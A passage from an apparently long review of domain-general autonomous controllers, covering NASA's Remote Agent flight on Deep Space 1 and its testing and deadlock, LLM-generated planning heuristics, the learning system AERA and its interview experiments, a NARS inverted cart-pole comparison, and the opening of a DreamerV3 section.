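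The executive carries out the plan by breaking each task into commands, running several tasks in parallel, and checking that the conditions they depend on still hold. The plan usually gives it a range of start times instead of an exact time, so a short delay does no harm. More of the executive's knowledge is written as ordinary procedures. In the thrusting procedure, if the engine is in standby, the executive sets the thrust and waits for confirmation before it changes the steering mode. If the engine is already thrusting, it only adjusts the level.

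The third engine, Livingstone, works out what state the hardware is in. Its model gives each component a set of modes. A power switch has seven: on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. For each known mode, the model describes roughly what the sensors should show, such as some current or none. When the readings don't fit, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them.

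Suppose the executive has commanded a switch to turn off, but its position sensor still shows "on" and a second sensor still detects current. If each component fails one time in a thousand, the chance of a stuck switch is one in a thousand, while the chance of both sensors failing at once is one in a million. Livingstone therefore diagnoses a stuck switch. If the second sensor detected no current, Livingstone would diagnose a faulty position sensor instead. The model of Deep Space 1 had 12 switches, which alone allow 7^12, or about 14 billion, combinations of modes, so Livingstone tries the most likely combinations first instead of listing them all. It then uses the same model to find the easiest way to restore whatever the executive needs.

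### From a goal to a command

Operators gave Remote Agent two goals for the flight: to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The first goal doesn't mention a camera, but the planner's model included the rule that determining the orbit requires pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for which ones to use. The model also required the camera to point at an asteroid while taking its picture. The planner therefore added a turn, queried the steering software for how long it would take, and scheduled it before the picture, when the engine would be off.

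The executive then received a task called, roughly, "take navigation images" and broke it into commands for single snapshots. It sent these one at a time while checking that the camera stayed on. Livingstone observed each command, predicted what the sensors should show next, and reported whether the command had worked.

To test how Remote Agent would respond to a fault, the team fed it false sensor readings that made the camera's power switch appear to be stuck on. When the executive sent the planned command to turn the camera off after it took pictures, Livingstone predicted that the current would fall to zero. The readings didn't show this, so Livingstone diagnosed the switch as still on and recommended trying again. After repeated attempts, it diagnosed the switch as permanently stuck. The executive could no longer complete the plan, so it dropped the rest, put the spacecraft into a safe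 standby state, and requested a new plan that accounted for the stuck switch. The planner produced one that pursued the remaining goals with the camera on.

This worked in flight without help from the ground, but each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate on the probe's 20 MHz processor. That delay is acceptable during a quiet cruise, but Muscettola and colleagues point out that going into standby during a comet encounter would lose all the science, because the comet would be out of sight before a new plan was ready.

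### What people still had to make

The model was a large piece of task-specific engineering, although it covered only part of the spacecraft in one phase of its mission. Livingstone's part described 57 components. The planner and executive had their own models, so knowledge of a single subsystem, such as the camera, was spread across three teams. Bernard and colleagues describe writing the list of goals as a "black art" that only one or two people had mastered. The whole effort cost $8 million between 1995 and 1999, but that includes building the engines, so we can't infer from it what a second mission would have cost.

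The models were fairly stable. Engineers had written the first versions by April 1997, and those for the executive and Livingstone didn't change over the next year and a half. The planner's model did change, but only to make the search more efficient. This suggests that facts and search advice were less separate in practice than in the design, since people had to rewrite the facts to help the planner find plans in time.

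### Testing a planner

A planner can fail by producing a wrong plan or by running out of time before it produces one. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, would have liked to prove that the model could never lead to a plan that broke a requirement, but they thought this was almost certainly impossible in general, so they relied on tests. They saw little point in checking plans against the model that had produced them. They therefore wrote a second set of requirements in formal logic, asked spacecraft engineers to review an English version, and had a program check every plan against the formal requirements.

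The most realistic simulators used spare flight hardware and ran no faster than real time. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore did most of the testing on simpler simulators, where they tried about 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting conditions. The final 289 cases took six work-weeks to run and analyse, of which running them took about half a day. Half of the effort went into updating the tests after someone had changed the model or an interface.

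Twenty parameters described each test case, including the starting value of the planner's random number generator. The team could not test every combination, so it chose cases that covered every pair of values. Three yes-or-no parameters have eight combinations, for example, but four tests cover all the pairs: no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so large systems need far fewer tests than exhaustive testing would require. However, this method can miss a fault that needs three particular values at once, just as these four tests would miss one that appears only for yes-yes-yes. The team's tests missed a real bug that depended on the engine's start-up time, the time until the next pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid, and the team found it by luck.

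Aircraft software has agreed measures of test coverage. Smith and colleagues knew of no such measures for planners, so they could not objectively tell how much their 289 test cases had missed.

This got worse in March 1999, when the mission's managers asked for a shorter run with less thrusting and the team compressed a six-day scenario into two days. That removed the spare time between activities, and the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. Turns could also take over an hour, while the tests had assumed 20 minutes at most. It was too late to redo everything, so the team concentrated on whether Remote Agent would find a plan in time if a fault forced it to replan.

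The fault could occur at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. Using their knowledge of the model, the engineers worked out by hand 25 times at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 cases at, near and between these boundaries. They found two new bugs and concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, or about 14 minutes of the two days. They prepared a procedure in case this happened. The estimate is useful but not a proof. It depends on the engineers having found all the boundaries, and it holds only for that scenario.

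Published bug counts for the Remote Agent differ. Nayak and colleagues report over 800 in six months. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give 100 to 200 in 18 months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports over two years, some of which were requests or reminders. Developers fixed many bugs without filing a report, so the three papers may have counted different things.

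It is also unclear how many of the planner's faults were in its general engine. Bernard and colleagues attribute less than 10% of the planner's 233 reports to the engine and about 45% to the model. Smith and colleagues attribute 57 of 193 defects, or 30%, to the engine. The engine had fewer faults than the hand-written parts in both counts, but it looks much less finished in the second.

As the flight approached, the team became reluctant to fix bugs. A board reviewed 66 proposed changes and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Every fix produced a program that nobody had fully tested, so it was often safer to leave a known bug alone and avoid the situation that triggered it. A controller that learns in operation keeps changing, so its operators could not make this choice.

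### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday, 17 May. The team soon became worried because the planner's search was following a different path from the one they had seen on the ground. The file of target asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the simulator's copy, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, and its plan was correct. Even a perfectly repeatable planner could have surprised its builders in this way, because they were wrong about its input.

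At about seven the next morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally. The team used low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the experiment's objectives achieved. By late afternoon they had found the cause.

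The executive consists of several threads, which are sequences of instructions that share a processor. The processor switches between them, and programmers can't easily tell when. Two of these threads depended on signals from each other. Before going to sleep, one of them checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. Almost always this worked, but the following order of events was fatal:

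1. Thread A checks the counter, finds no new signal and decides to sleep.
2. Before A is asleep, the processor switches to thread B, which sends a signal. Nobody is waiting for it yet, so it has no effect.
3. Thread B waits for an answer from A.
4. Thread A goes to sleep and waits for the signal that it has just missed.

Each thread then waits forever for the other, which is called a deadlock. The remedy is to have A check and go to sleep within one critical section, a piece of code that other threads may not interrupt. B's signal must then come either before the check, which will detect it, or after A is asleep, when it will wake A.

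The deadlock had never occurred in over 300 hours of system testing, although the two threads had gone through the same race condition thousands of times. Two threads of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and testers don't control which one occurs. The order also depends on what else the computer is doing, so it may differ between the ground and space.

NASA researchers had already found the same mistake elsewhere in the executive. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues studied part of it with SPIN, a model checker, which explores every state that a model of a program can reach, in every possible order of the threads' steps. The researchers first reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model by hand, which took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN could then check a version of the model in 20 seconds or less. It exposed five errors that the developers acknowledged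 testing would not have found. In one, a thread that watched for faults could miss a signal that arrived after the thread tested whether to sleep but before it fell asleep. The researchers suggested a critical section as a fix.

This did not prevent the deadlock in flight because programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study ended. The study was meant to evaluate the method, and the group did not have the resources to check the whole executive.

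After the flight, the same group spent a weekend trying to find the error without being told where it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, others modelled them, and by Sunday morning their tool had found the deadlock. The result is impressive, but it was not quite a blind test because some members recognised the pattern from 1997 and knew where to look. Their models also left out details without proof that this was harmless. A model checker covers every ordering of the events in the model, but it can miss errors that depend on the omitted details.

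### The second run

The team wrote a patch for the deadlock and designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, then tested both overnight. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but decided not to send the patch, because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. They could also shut Remote Agent down with a single command.

The new scenario ran on Friday. The deadlock did not recur, but a message about the ion engine got lost between the flight software and Remote Agent. Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state, and the executive stopped the engine's start-up sequence. The mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent completed the rest of the scenario. Nayak and colleagues report that the two runs together met 100% of the objectives. Each objective was an ability to demonstrate, such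 as replanning after a failure, and one success was enough to meet it, so the figure doesn't measure how often Remote Agent would succeed.

### Was generality to blame?

The deadlock came from an ordinary mistake in hand-written code for coordinating threads, of a kind that also occurs in software built for a single task. The planner had nothing to do with it, so the deadlock is not evidence against general controllers. The planner showed no faults in little more than a day of operation, but that is too short a time to establish that it was reliable.

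The faulty code was in the reusable part of the executive. Bernard and colleagues admit that they had aimed their tests at the models and expected those tests to cover the engines too. They conclude that engines should be formally verified, and that the expense is easier to justify because many missions can share it.

 

The executive's generality also made timing errors harder to find. A traditional sequencer sends commands at fixed times, whereas an executive that pursues several goals at once, watches for faults and requests new plans needs many interacting threads. Proving the engine correct would also leave the models unchecked, and every mission needs new ones. Bernard and colleagues found that even small changes to a model needed laborious analysis, because parts written under different assumptions could interact in unexpected ways.

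### The price of a general planner

Remote Agent had no competing controller on board, so its flight can't show how much performance a general planner gives up. Planning competitions provide better evidence. Since 1998, researchers have regularly run their planners on shared sets of problems written in a common language, PDDL. A PDDL domain file holds the hand-written domain model, and a separate task file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

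*The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) analyses the 2002 event, which had 14 entries. Eleven planners were fully automatic and used only the PDDL files. The other three also used knowledge that their designers had written for each domain. In a delivery domain, for example, this might include a rule never to move a parcel that has reached its destination. The rule is obvious to a person, but a general planner may waste a lot of time on plans that break it.

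The organisers set 508 problems for the automatic planners and 904 for the hand-tailored ones, which received extra, larger problems in most domains. Only one automatic planner, MIPS, attempted all 508. SHOP2, a hand-tailored planner that uses hierarchical task networks, attempted all 904 and solved almost all of them. The totals don't measure the gap exactly because the problem sets differed, but tailored knowledge clearly allowed planners to handle larger problems.

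The effort of writing that knowledge is much harder to measure. Long and Fox wanted to measure it but could not find a useful way. The designers had to study each new domain, guess which rules would help, and test them, all within about two months. A comparison that counts only solved problems omits this work and so makes the tailored planners look better than they should.

### Heuristics written by language models

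Language models can now do some of this work. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked them to write planning heuristics, functions that estimate how many actions remain before the goal. The planner always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, so a good heuristic lets it find a plan while exploring few unnecessary states.

The standard general heuristic, h^FF, makes its estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything. A van that drives from A to B then counts as being in both places. This works for any domain, but it can be badly misleading. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the end, using each spanner only once. If the worker walks past a spanner that the job requires, the job can't be finished. In the easier version,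 the worker still counts as being at every earlier place and used spanners remain usable, so the estimate doesn't show that the job has become impossible.

For each of eight domains, the researchers gave a language model the PDDL file, two example tasks, and sample heuristics for two other domains, and asked 25 times for a heuristic in Python. They ran all 25 on 99 training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and tested it on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. The table shows how many tasks the same planner solved with no heuristic, with h^FF, and with the heuristics that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote.

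| Domain (90 tasks each) | No heuristic | h^FF | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 22 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 120 | 243 | 373 |

The heuristics from DeepSeek R1 cost about 77 cents per domain and solved more tasks than the general heuristic h^FF, even though h^FF ran in a much faster planner written in C++. In Floortile and Sokoban, however, the general heuristic remained slightly better, and heuristics from a small model derived from R1 solved only 214 tasks, fewer than h^FF. These models date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

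The division of labour matters more here than the score. Language models of the time often produced invalid plans when asked to plan directly. In this method, the model writes the heuristic and the planner builds the plan, checking every action against the PDDL file, so a bad heuristic can waste time but can't make a plan invalid. Corrêa and colleagues can therefore use tailored knowledge without having to trust it. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) belongs to the same line of work, in which language models write programs for planners to use.

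The guarantee does not cover how long planning takes. Even with the best heuristics, the planner failed to solve 347 of the 720 tasks within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. For a spacecraft waiting in standby, a late plan may be as bad as none. The Remote Agent team had estimated that this failure would occur for 0.5% of start times.

People also still had to write the PDDL files and supply the training tasks. Other researchers have used language models to generate the domain models from ordinary descriptions, which would remove more of the manual work but is riskier. If a generated model omits the requirement that a camera point at its target, the planner can produce plans that satisfy the model but don't work on the spacecraft. Catching the mistake would require an independent statement of the requirements, like the second set that the Remote Agent team wrote by hand.

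## A learning controller designed to be domain-independent: AERA

Remote Agent could control Deep Space 1 because engineers had described the probe to it in detail, and a different machine would have needed a different description. AERA's designers wanted AERA to write most of such a description itself, from what it observes while it works, so that people would supply only a general engine and a small seed. Nivel and colleagues built a prototype and tested whether it could learn to conduct an interview by watching people do it.

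### The case for learning in operation

Engineers who design a control system normally assume that they know its environment and how to do the job there. Nivel and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in rich environments. A robot that moves furniture between offices, for example, will meet objects and obstacles that nobody listed in advance. A complete description would be too long to write and would soon be out of date, so the system has to learn some of what it needs to know while it operates.

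The problem also arises in closely regulated work. *Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) examined arrival control, the job of keeping incoming aircraft moving and a minimum distance apart. New directives can change the rules from one day to the next. Programmers could rewrite the software each time, but Bieger and Thórisson would prefer a system that air traffic controllers could tell about the change.

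If designers don't know what a system will have to learn, they can't prepare a separate format for each kind of knowledge, such as maps for places and grammars for speech. AERA therefore stores all its knowledge in one format and applies the same learning and planning procedures to all of it. Each piece of knowledge is very small, so AERA can replace one without disturbing the others and can use the same piece in several skills.

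The argument also relies on the AI researcher Pei Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, which states that a real system will always have too little knowledge, time and memory to work out the best possible action. Nivel and colleagues therefore expect only a best effort from AERA and don't claim to have built the kind of universal problem solver that AI researchers hoped for in the 1950s.

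This is why they accept that behaviour varies with experience. A controller that has found a better method shouldn't have to repeat the old one, but it should still achieve the same result, just as a commuter who hears about roadworks takes different streets and still arrives at nine. They expect AERA to be consistent in this sense because it keeps models that predict well and discards those that don't. This works only if the environment is as regular as they assume, and they concede that the system's changes to itself would be useless in a very deceptive or hostile one.

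The argument is strongest for the parts of a job that nobody can foresee. Its proponents consider purpose-built devices more efficient for well-defined jobs such as speech recognition. AERA treats these devices as part of the world it has to learn about. Each device reports the command it actually carried out, so AERA can learn to recognise a failing motor.

### Models that predict and plan

AERA records each observation as a fact, with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a period during which the fact holds. A model represents one pattern of facts as leading to another. For example, if a hand is at position p and receives a command to move by d, it will then be at p + d. AERA can run this model forwards to predict that a hand at 2 that moves by 5 will end up at 7. It can also run the model backwards to turn the goal of having that hand at 7 into the subgoal of issuing the command to move by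 5. Remote Agent used separate hand-written models for these two jobs.

In the first interview experiment, the prototype learned that it must grasp an object before moving it. Its seed already described how the hand moves and how grabbing links an object to the hand, but not how to move an object. A simplified version, with all positions on a line, shows how the learning works:

1. The prototype has the goal that a cube be at 7, and the cube is at 2. A person grabs the cube and moves a hand from 2 to 7, and the cube arrives at 7. No model had predicted this.
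2. The unexpected success starts a search through recent observations for a possible cause. The hand moved, so AERA builds a model in which the cube moves by d whenever the hand moves by d.
3. The person lets go and moves the empty hand from 7 to 3. The new model predicts that the cube will move to 3 as well, but it stays at 7. This failure starts another search, and AERA builds a further model, which states that the first one works only when the hand is holding the cube.
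4. The prototype now gets the goal of having the cube at 4, with its own hand at 3. Working backwards, it finds that the cube must move by −3, so the hand must move by −3 while holding it. To hold the cube, the hand must grab it, and to grab it, the hand must be at 7. The commands are therefore to move by 4, grab, move by −3 and release.

In the second step, AERA guesses at a cause from the order of events, which is weak evidence. If someone had coughed just before the cube moved, the system might also have built a model in which coughing moves cubes. Nivel and colleagues accept this, because they consider explanation under these conditions to be closer to guessing than to proving. They rely on later predictions to expose the bad guesses. Each model has a score:

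reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

AERA scores a model by dividing its number of correct predictions by its total number of predictions plus 1. The added 1 keeps new models from scoring too high. A model that was right on its only attempt scores 1/2, while one that was right 99 times out of 100 scores 99/101, or about 0.98. If the score falls below a threshold, AERA stops using the model's predictions but continues to check them, so the model can recover. AERA deletes the model if its score falls below a second, lower threshold.

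Under this formula, an established model's score falls slowly when its predictions start to fail. After 1,000 correct predictions and no failures, a model would need 1,000 failures for its score to fall below one half, even if the environment had changed long before. AERA therefore decides whether to suspend a model using a version of the score based on a fixed number of observations.

Errors also accumulate when one model's prediction feeds into another. AERA multiplies the reliabilities of all the models in a chain, so five models with a reliability of 0.9 each give a prediction with a likelihood of only 0.59.

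AERA must also learn when a model applies. Suppose it must predict which buses go to the university, and two yellow buses on line 19 with different number plates both go there. AERA keeps what the two cases share, "yellow, line 19", and drops the plate. If yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 then turn out to go elsewhere, the same method produces the rule that yellow buses don't go to the university. That rule is too broad because it includes line 19, so AERA adds another model that blocks the rule for that line.

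### Choosing what to compute

A system with thousands of models can draw far more inferences than it has time for. AERA treats each inference as a small job and does the most valuable ones first. Part of a job's value comes from the urgency of the fact it would process:

urgency = 1 − (time left) / (longest time left for any fact + U)

U is a small constant that prevents the least urgent fact from scoring zero. Suppose U is 1 second and there are two facts. The first has 2 seconds left and a likelihood of 0.5, and the second has 9 seconds left and a likelihood of 0.9. Their urgencies are 0.8 and 0.1. AERA multiplies urgency by likelihood, which gives 0.40 and 0.09, so the first fact scores higher even though it is less certain. AERA then multiplies the result by a measure of how useful the model has been for the system's current goals.

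AERA recalculates these priorities frequently, and a job may wait or never run. This rules out the advance scheduling proofs used for standard real-time systems, but it lets AERA keep working on the jobs that seem most important when it is overloaded.

Learning competes for time in the same way. AERA puts the most effort into building new models where its success rate has changed most without explanation. It also measures its delays and the share of jobs it cancels. If it falls behind, it can use fewer models or lower the priority of some goals. Nivel and colleagues had implemented this self-control by 2013 but did not use it in the interview experiments.

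### What AERA cannot rewrite

AERA consists of a memory, which holds the models, and an executive, the fixed program that runs them. The executive contains the procedures for matching patterns, checking predictions, building models and scheduling jobs. AERA cannot change these procedures or the way it manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues reason that a system that could change its motivations might escape the constraints its designers imposed.

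This keeps the constraints in place but doesn't guarantee that AERA will satisfy them. Programmers give AERA its top-level goals as "drives", which can also express constraints. Before pursuing a subgoal, AERA predicts the effects on its other goals. It drops the subgoal if it predicts that a goal with a higher expected value will fail, and otherwise goes ahead. Because AERA treats a constraint like any other goal, the constraint is safe only if AERA predicts the violation and gives the constraint enough weight. Those predictions come from learned models, which may be wrong.

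Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of AERA's designers, had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a much stricter design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody had built one by 2013, and Nivel and colleagues thought finding the proofs would be extremely hard. AERA needs no proofs. It adds a new model immediately but gives it a low reliability, so the model has little influence until it has predicted well. It removes a model only after the model has performed badly.

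Their conclusion that AERA doesn't need protection against destructive changes to itself seems too strong. A model loses reliability only when its predictions fail, so the system may have to make a mistake before it can correct it. A mistake may cause an awkward pause in an interview, but it could destroy two aircraft in collision avoidance.

One advantage of AERA over a neural network is that people can read its models. Bieger and Thórisson rated several kinds of AI against their requirements for air traffic control by inspecting the designs, without running them. They judged AERA's models to be legible and small enough to verify individually, and thought that people could trace its decisions with some further work. However, verifying each model separately doesn't show how thousands of them will behave together, especially when which ones run depends on the schedule. Bieger and Thórisson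 also admit that AERA is highly complex, hard to use and poorly documented.

Their choice of air traffic control is surprising, because the 2013 design excluded missions that require rigorous determinism. They observe that major errors are unacceptable in this field, and that even a system that outperforms people on average may be unacceptable if it could fail unpredictably. They therefore propose introducing automation one task at a time, alongside a human controller who can switch off individual tasks.

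### The interview experiments

Two people held an interview in a simulated video conference, where each saw the other as an animated figure across a table of objects. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones recorded their speech. The prototype observed them until it could accurately predict all the main types of event, and then it took over as either interviewer or interviewee.

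| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One person tells the other to pick up objects and put them down | One person asks the other about materials and recycling |
| Objects | Three cubes and two spheres, in red or blue | A can, two bottles, a box, a newspaper and a wooden cube |
| Language | Instructions built from a few fixed fragments | 100 words in many combinations |
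| Time observed | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the prototype learned to give orders in sequence, such as "take a blue cube" and then "put it there", and to point while it said "there". It also learned that it could ask the interviewee to move an object instead of moving it itself. Its handling of pronouns shows how the design is supposed to work. Nobody had written a rule for them, but the prototype interpreted "it" as the object that currently had the highest priority in its own schedule.

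The second experiment took nearly 500 times as much observation as the first. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the more complex sentences, for which the prototype had been given no grammar. The prototype learned to put words in the right order, to answer questions appropriately and to look at or point to the object being discussed.

The prototype had seen the interviewer interrupt when an interview was about to exceed its time limit. When the prototype played the interviewer, the interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which the prototype had never seen anyone do. It predicted that it would miss the deadline and interrupted. This suggests that it had learned something about why interrupting was useful, and not only when in the interview to expect it.

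### What people supplied

The prototype learned from preprocessed data rather than raw sound or video. A commercial speech recogniser turned speech into words. In the second experiment, a filter removed any word outside the permitted 100 because the recogniser made too many mistakes. Another program analysed pitch and pauses. The motion trackers supplied the coordinates of labelled body parts.

The seed contained commands to move the hand, grab, release and point, and models of what some of these commands do. It also contained categories for describing events, including object type, colour, speech and each person's role. The designers gave the system the goal of pleasing the interviewer, and specified that the interviewer was pleased after saying "thank you" or asking another question. For the second experiment, they added models that rewarded the interviewee for speaking and the interviewer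 for getting the interviewee to speak.

AERA would need a different seed to control a power grid, because that task involves no hand movements and no one saying "thank you". Nivel and colleagues say that programmers write the top-level models by hand to help a new system start learning in a new domain. In a 2020 abstract in *Selected Publications & Presentations*, Thorisson gives two conditions for domain independence. The seed must refer to variables that the system can observe, and anything new must share at least one feature with existing knowledge. AERA's claim to domain independence thus applies to its executive and its way of learning. The experiments did not test whether a trained system could move to another domain.

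AERA reduced task-specific engineering. Nobody had to specify the dialogue rules, the grammar for the second experiment or the timing of gestures. But people had to demonstrate the task for 20 hours, and they had already solved much of the perception problem with purpose-built devices.

### How much the experiments show

The prototype's lack of errors is impressive, but its true error rate is hard to infer. In the second experiment, it was recorded for tens of minutes in each role. At the pace of the human interviews, about 400 turns an hour, half an hour contains about 200 turns. If the turns were independent, no errors in 200 turns would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That may be good enough for an interview, but an aircraft needs much stronger assurance.

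Nivel and colleagues looked for errors by inspecting the videos. They also used a statistical method that finds events recurring in the same order with similar timing. One pattern of 49 events, covering 77% of the total time, appeared in the human interviews and in those with the prototype in either role. This is good evidence that the prototype had learned the rhythm of the conversation. It doesn't establish that the answers were right, which people had to judge.

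The prototype watched two of its developers, and in the second experiment it then interacted with one of them. The developers improvised instead of following a script. Nivel and colleagues consider this a good reason to expect the skills to work with other people, but they did not test it. The developers knew what the system could handle and may have unintentionally avoided behavior that it could not.

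Both experiments were also in the same domain, and Nivel and colleagues did not train another learning system on the same recordings. Many of the answers in the second experiment were fixed facts, such as that untreated wood is biodegradable. A simpler program that matched stored answers to questions might have done part of the task, so it is hard to tell how much of the success required causal models.

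Each model was also limited to relating quantities by linear functions of the form y = ax + b. AERA could approximate some other relationships by applying a linear model repeatedly, such as predicting a moving object's path by adding a short step at the current speed each time. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that the system had difficulty with hidden causes, because it learned only when it observed something it had not predicted.

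According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), the first version of AERA relied on learning by observation. It could not devise and run an experiment to fill a gap in its knowledge. The team had tried making a system explore its own movements, but programmers had to insert goals by hand at the right moments, so the team left this exploration out of the interview prototype. They also said it was too early to show that the design would scale up.

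### A test with inverted controls

A sudden change in the environment tests a controller's ability to cope with the unforeseen more directly than an interview does. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues ran such a test on five learning systems in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021). They did not test AERA, but they did test a version of NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which Pei Wang designed around the same assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources as AERA. Both systems treat everything they know as open to revision and divide limited computing time among many small reasoning tasks. The other four systems tested used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward.

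The task was to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right every fiftieth of a second. A trial ended when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. In the main version of the test, each system trained until it averaged 195 steps, or 3.9 seconds, over 100 trials. The researchers then swapped the controls, so that the command for left pushed the cart right. Once the system had mastered the swapped controls, they switched them back.

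All five systems did much worse as soon as the controls changed, and several needed long retraining. After the controls returned to normal, only NARS did about as well as it had in the first phase. The longer one of the reinforcement learners had trained with inverted controls, the worse it did in the last phase, which suggests that the new training had overwritten the old.

The results are less one-sided than this makes them seem. Two of the reinforcement learners met the target faster after each swap. Eberding and colleagues say this is because these two kept trying random actions. NARS also had help from the researchers, who divided each of its four inputs into four ranges by hand because it can't use continuous measurements. For the pole's angle, they made the ranges narrowest close to upright. They point out that a similar division for one of the reinforcement learners gave it knowledge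 that the others lacked. NARS also needed a third action, doing nothing.

The researchers ran NARS only five times, compared with 30 times for most of the others, because they considered its behaviour deterministic. If they are right, NARS is a controller that learns and is still repeatable.

Eberding and colleagues expected AERA to handle the swap well. If many reliable models suddenly failed together, AERA would infer that the context had changed, set those models aside, and reload them when the old context returned, so it would not have to learn everything again. This expectation is plausible, but they left testing AERA on a changing task to the next phase of their research.

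### AERA since 2024

OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* says that the system is still under development and that agents built on it excel at handling situations their programmers could not anticipate. A more recent experiment, in Sheikhlar and Thórisson's *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy* (2024), gives the second claim some support on a small scale. The paper addresses a weakness of the original design, which could use a model only when the situation matched all of the model's conditions. For example, a system that had learned to grasp a large cube could not plan to grasp a large sphere.

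Their extension lets AERA drop a model's unmatched conditions if doing so would help it reach a goal. They taught a simulated robot arm to pick up a small cube with a narrow grip and a large cube with a wide one. They then gave it three objects of new shapes but familiar sizes, including a large sphere. The model for the large cube had four conditions, and the sphere met all of them except the shape. AERA removed that condition, gave the new version of the model a starting confidence of 3/4, and tried the wide grip. The grip worked, which raised the new version's confidence.

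The arm applied what it had learned to objects it had never grasped, without retraining. But the researchers had supplied both grips and described every object by its shape, size and position. The new objects also differed in shape, which didn't matter for choosing a grip. If the arm had met a cube of an unfamiliar size, the same method would have dropped size and kept shape, and only a failed grasp would have revealed the mistake. Sheikhlar and Thórisson leave larger problems and real robots to future work.

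### Who does the learning

Prominent researchers in mainstream AI have also criticized systems that stop learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment. Experts collect and filter the data, choose the sequence of training methods and design the rewards. If the finished model doesn't suit its environment, they have to build another one with new data. Dupoux and his colleagues describe this as outsourcing the learning to human experts instead of building it into the machine.

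That is a fair description of a model's parameters, which usually stay fixed in use. A fixed model can still use new information in its instructions or in notes saved from earlier work, so its behaviour can change without further training. The description of the human work is harder to dispute. Dupoux and colleagues note that learning from observation requires people to tailor the training data and exercises to each domain, while learning from action depends on well-specified rewards, which are rare outside artificial settings. These requirements resemble what AERA's designers had to supply.

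Dupoux and colleagues propose combining three parts. System A would learn by observing, System B would learn by acting, and System M would control when each one runs and which data it learns from. AERA's interview prototype learned in the manner of System A, and its fixed formulas for priority did some of the work of System M. Dupoux and colleagues suggest using an outer search modelled on evolution to find a good System M and good starting states for the other two, rather than writing formulas like AERA's by hand. The search would judge candidates by how well the resulting system learns and behaves.

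This could replace the hand-written seed, which is the most obvious piece of task-specific engineering in AERA. People would presumably still have to build the environments for the search and define success in them. The proposal is still a roadmap, so nobody knows how much engineering it would save.

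## One learning algorithm with fixed settings: DreamerV3

AERA's designers tested it on one kind of task, so their experiments couldn't show whether its way of learning works on others. DreamerV3, a learning algorithm from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, has been tested much more broadly. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that it learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot control, with a single configuration. It starts from scratch on each task.

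### Why reinforcement learning usually needs tuning

A reinforcement learning system adjusts its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. The policy maps what the system has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. An episode is one attempt at the task, such as one game. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less.

People must choose settings for these algorithms, such as how strongly each batch of experience changes the policy. Settings that suit one task often fail on another because rewards differ in size. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, point out that the highest scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Training usually penalises the square of a prediction error, so an error of 1 gives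 a penalty of 1 and an error of 1,000 gives a penalty of a million. Settings that produce suitable adjustments in Surround would produce far too large ones in Video Pinball.

Rewards also differ in frequency. Some games give one at every step, while others give none until the player has done something complicated. Many algorithms therefore add a small bonus for randomness in the policy, so that the agent keeps trying new things. The policy never settles if this bonus is too large compared with the rewards, and it may settle on the first thing that works if the bonus is too small.

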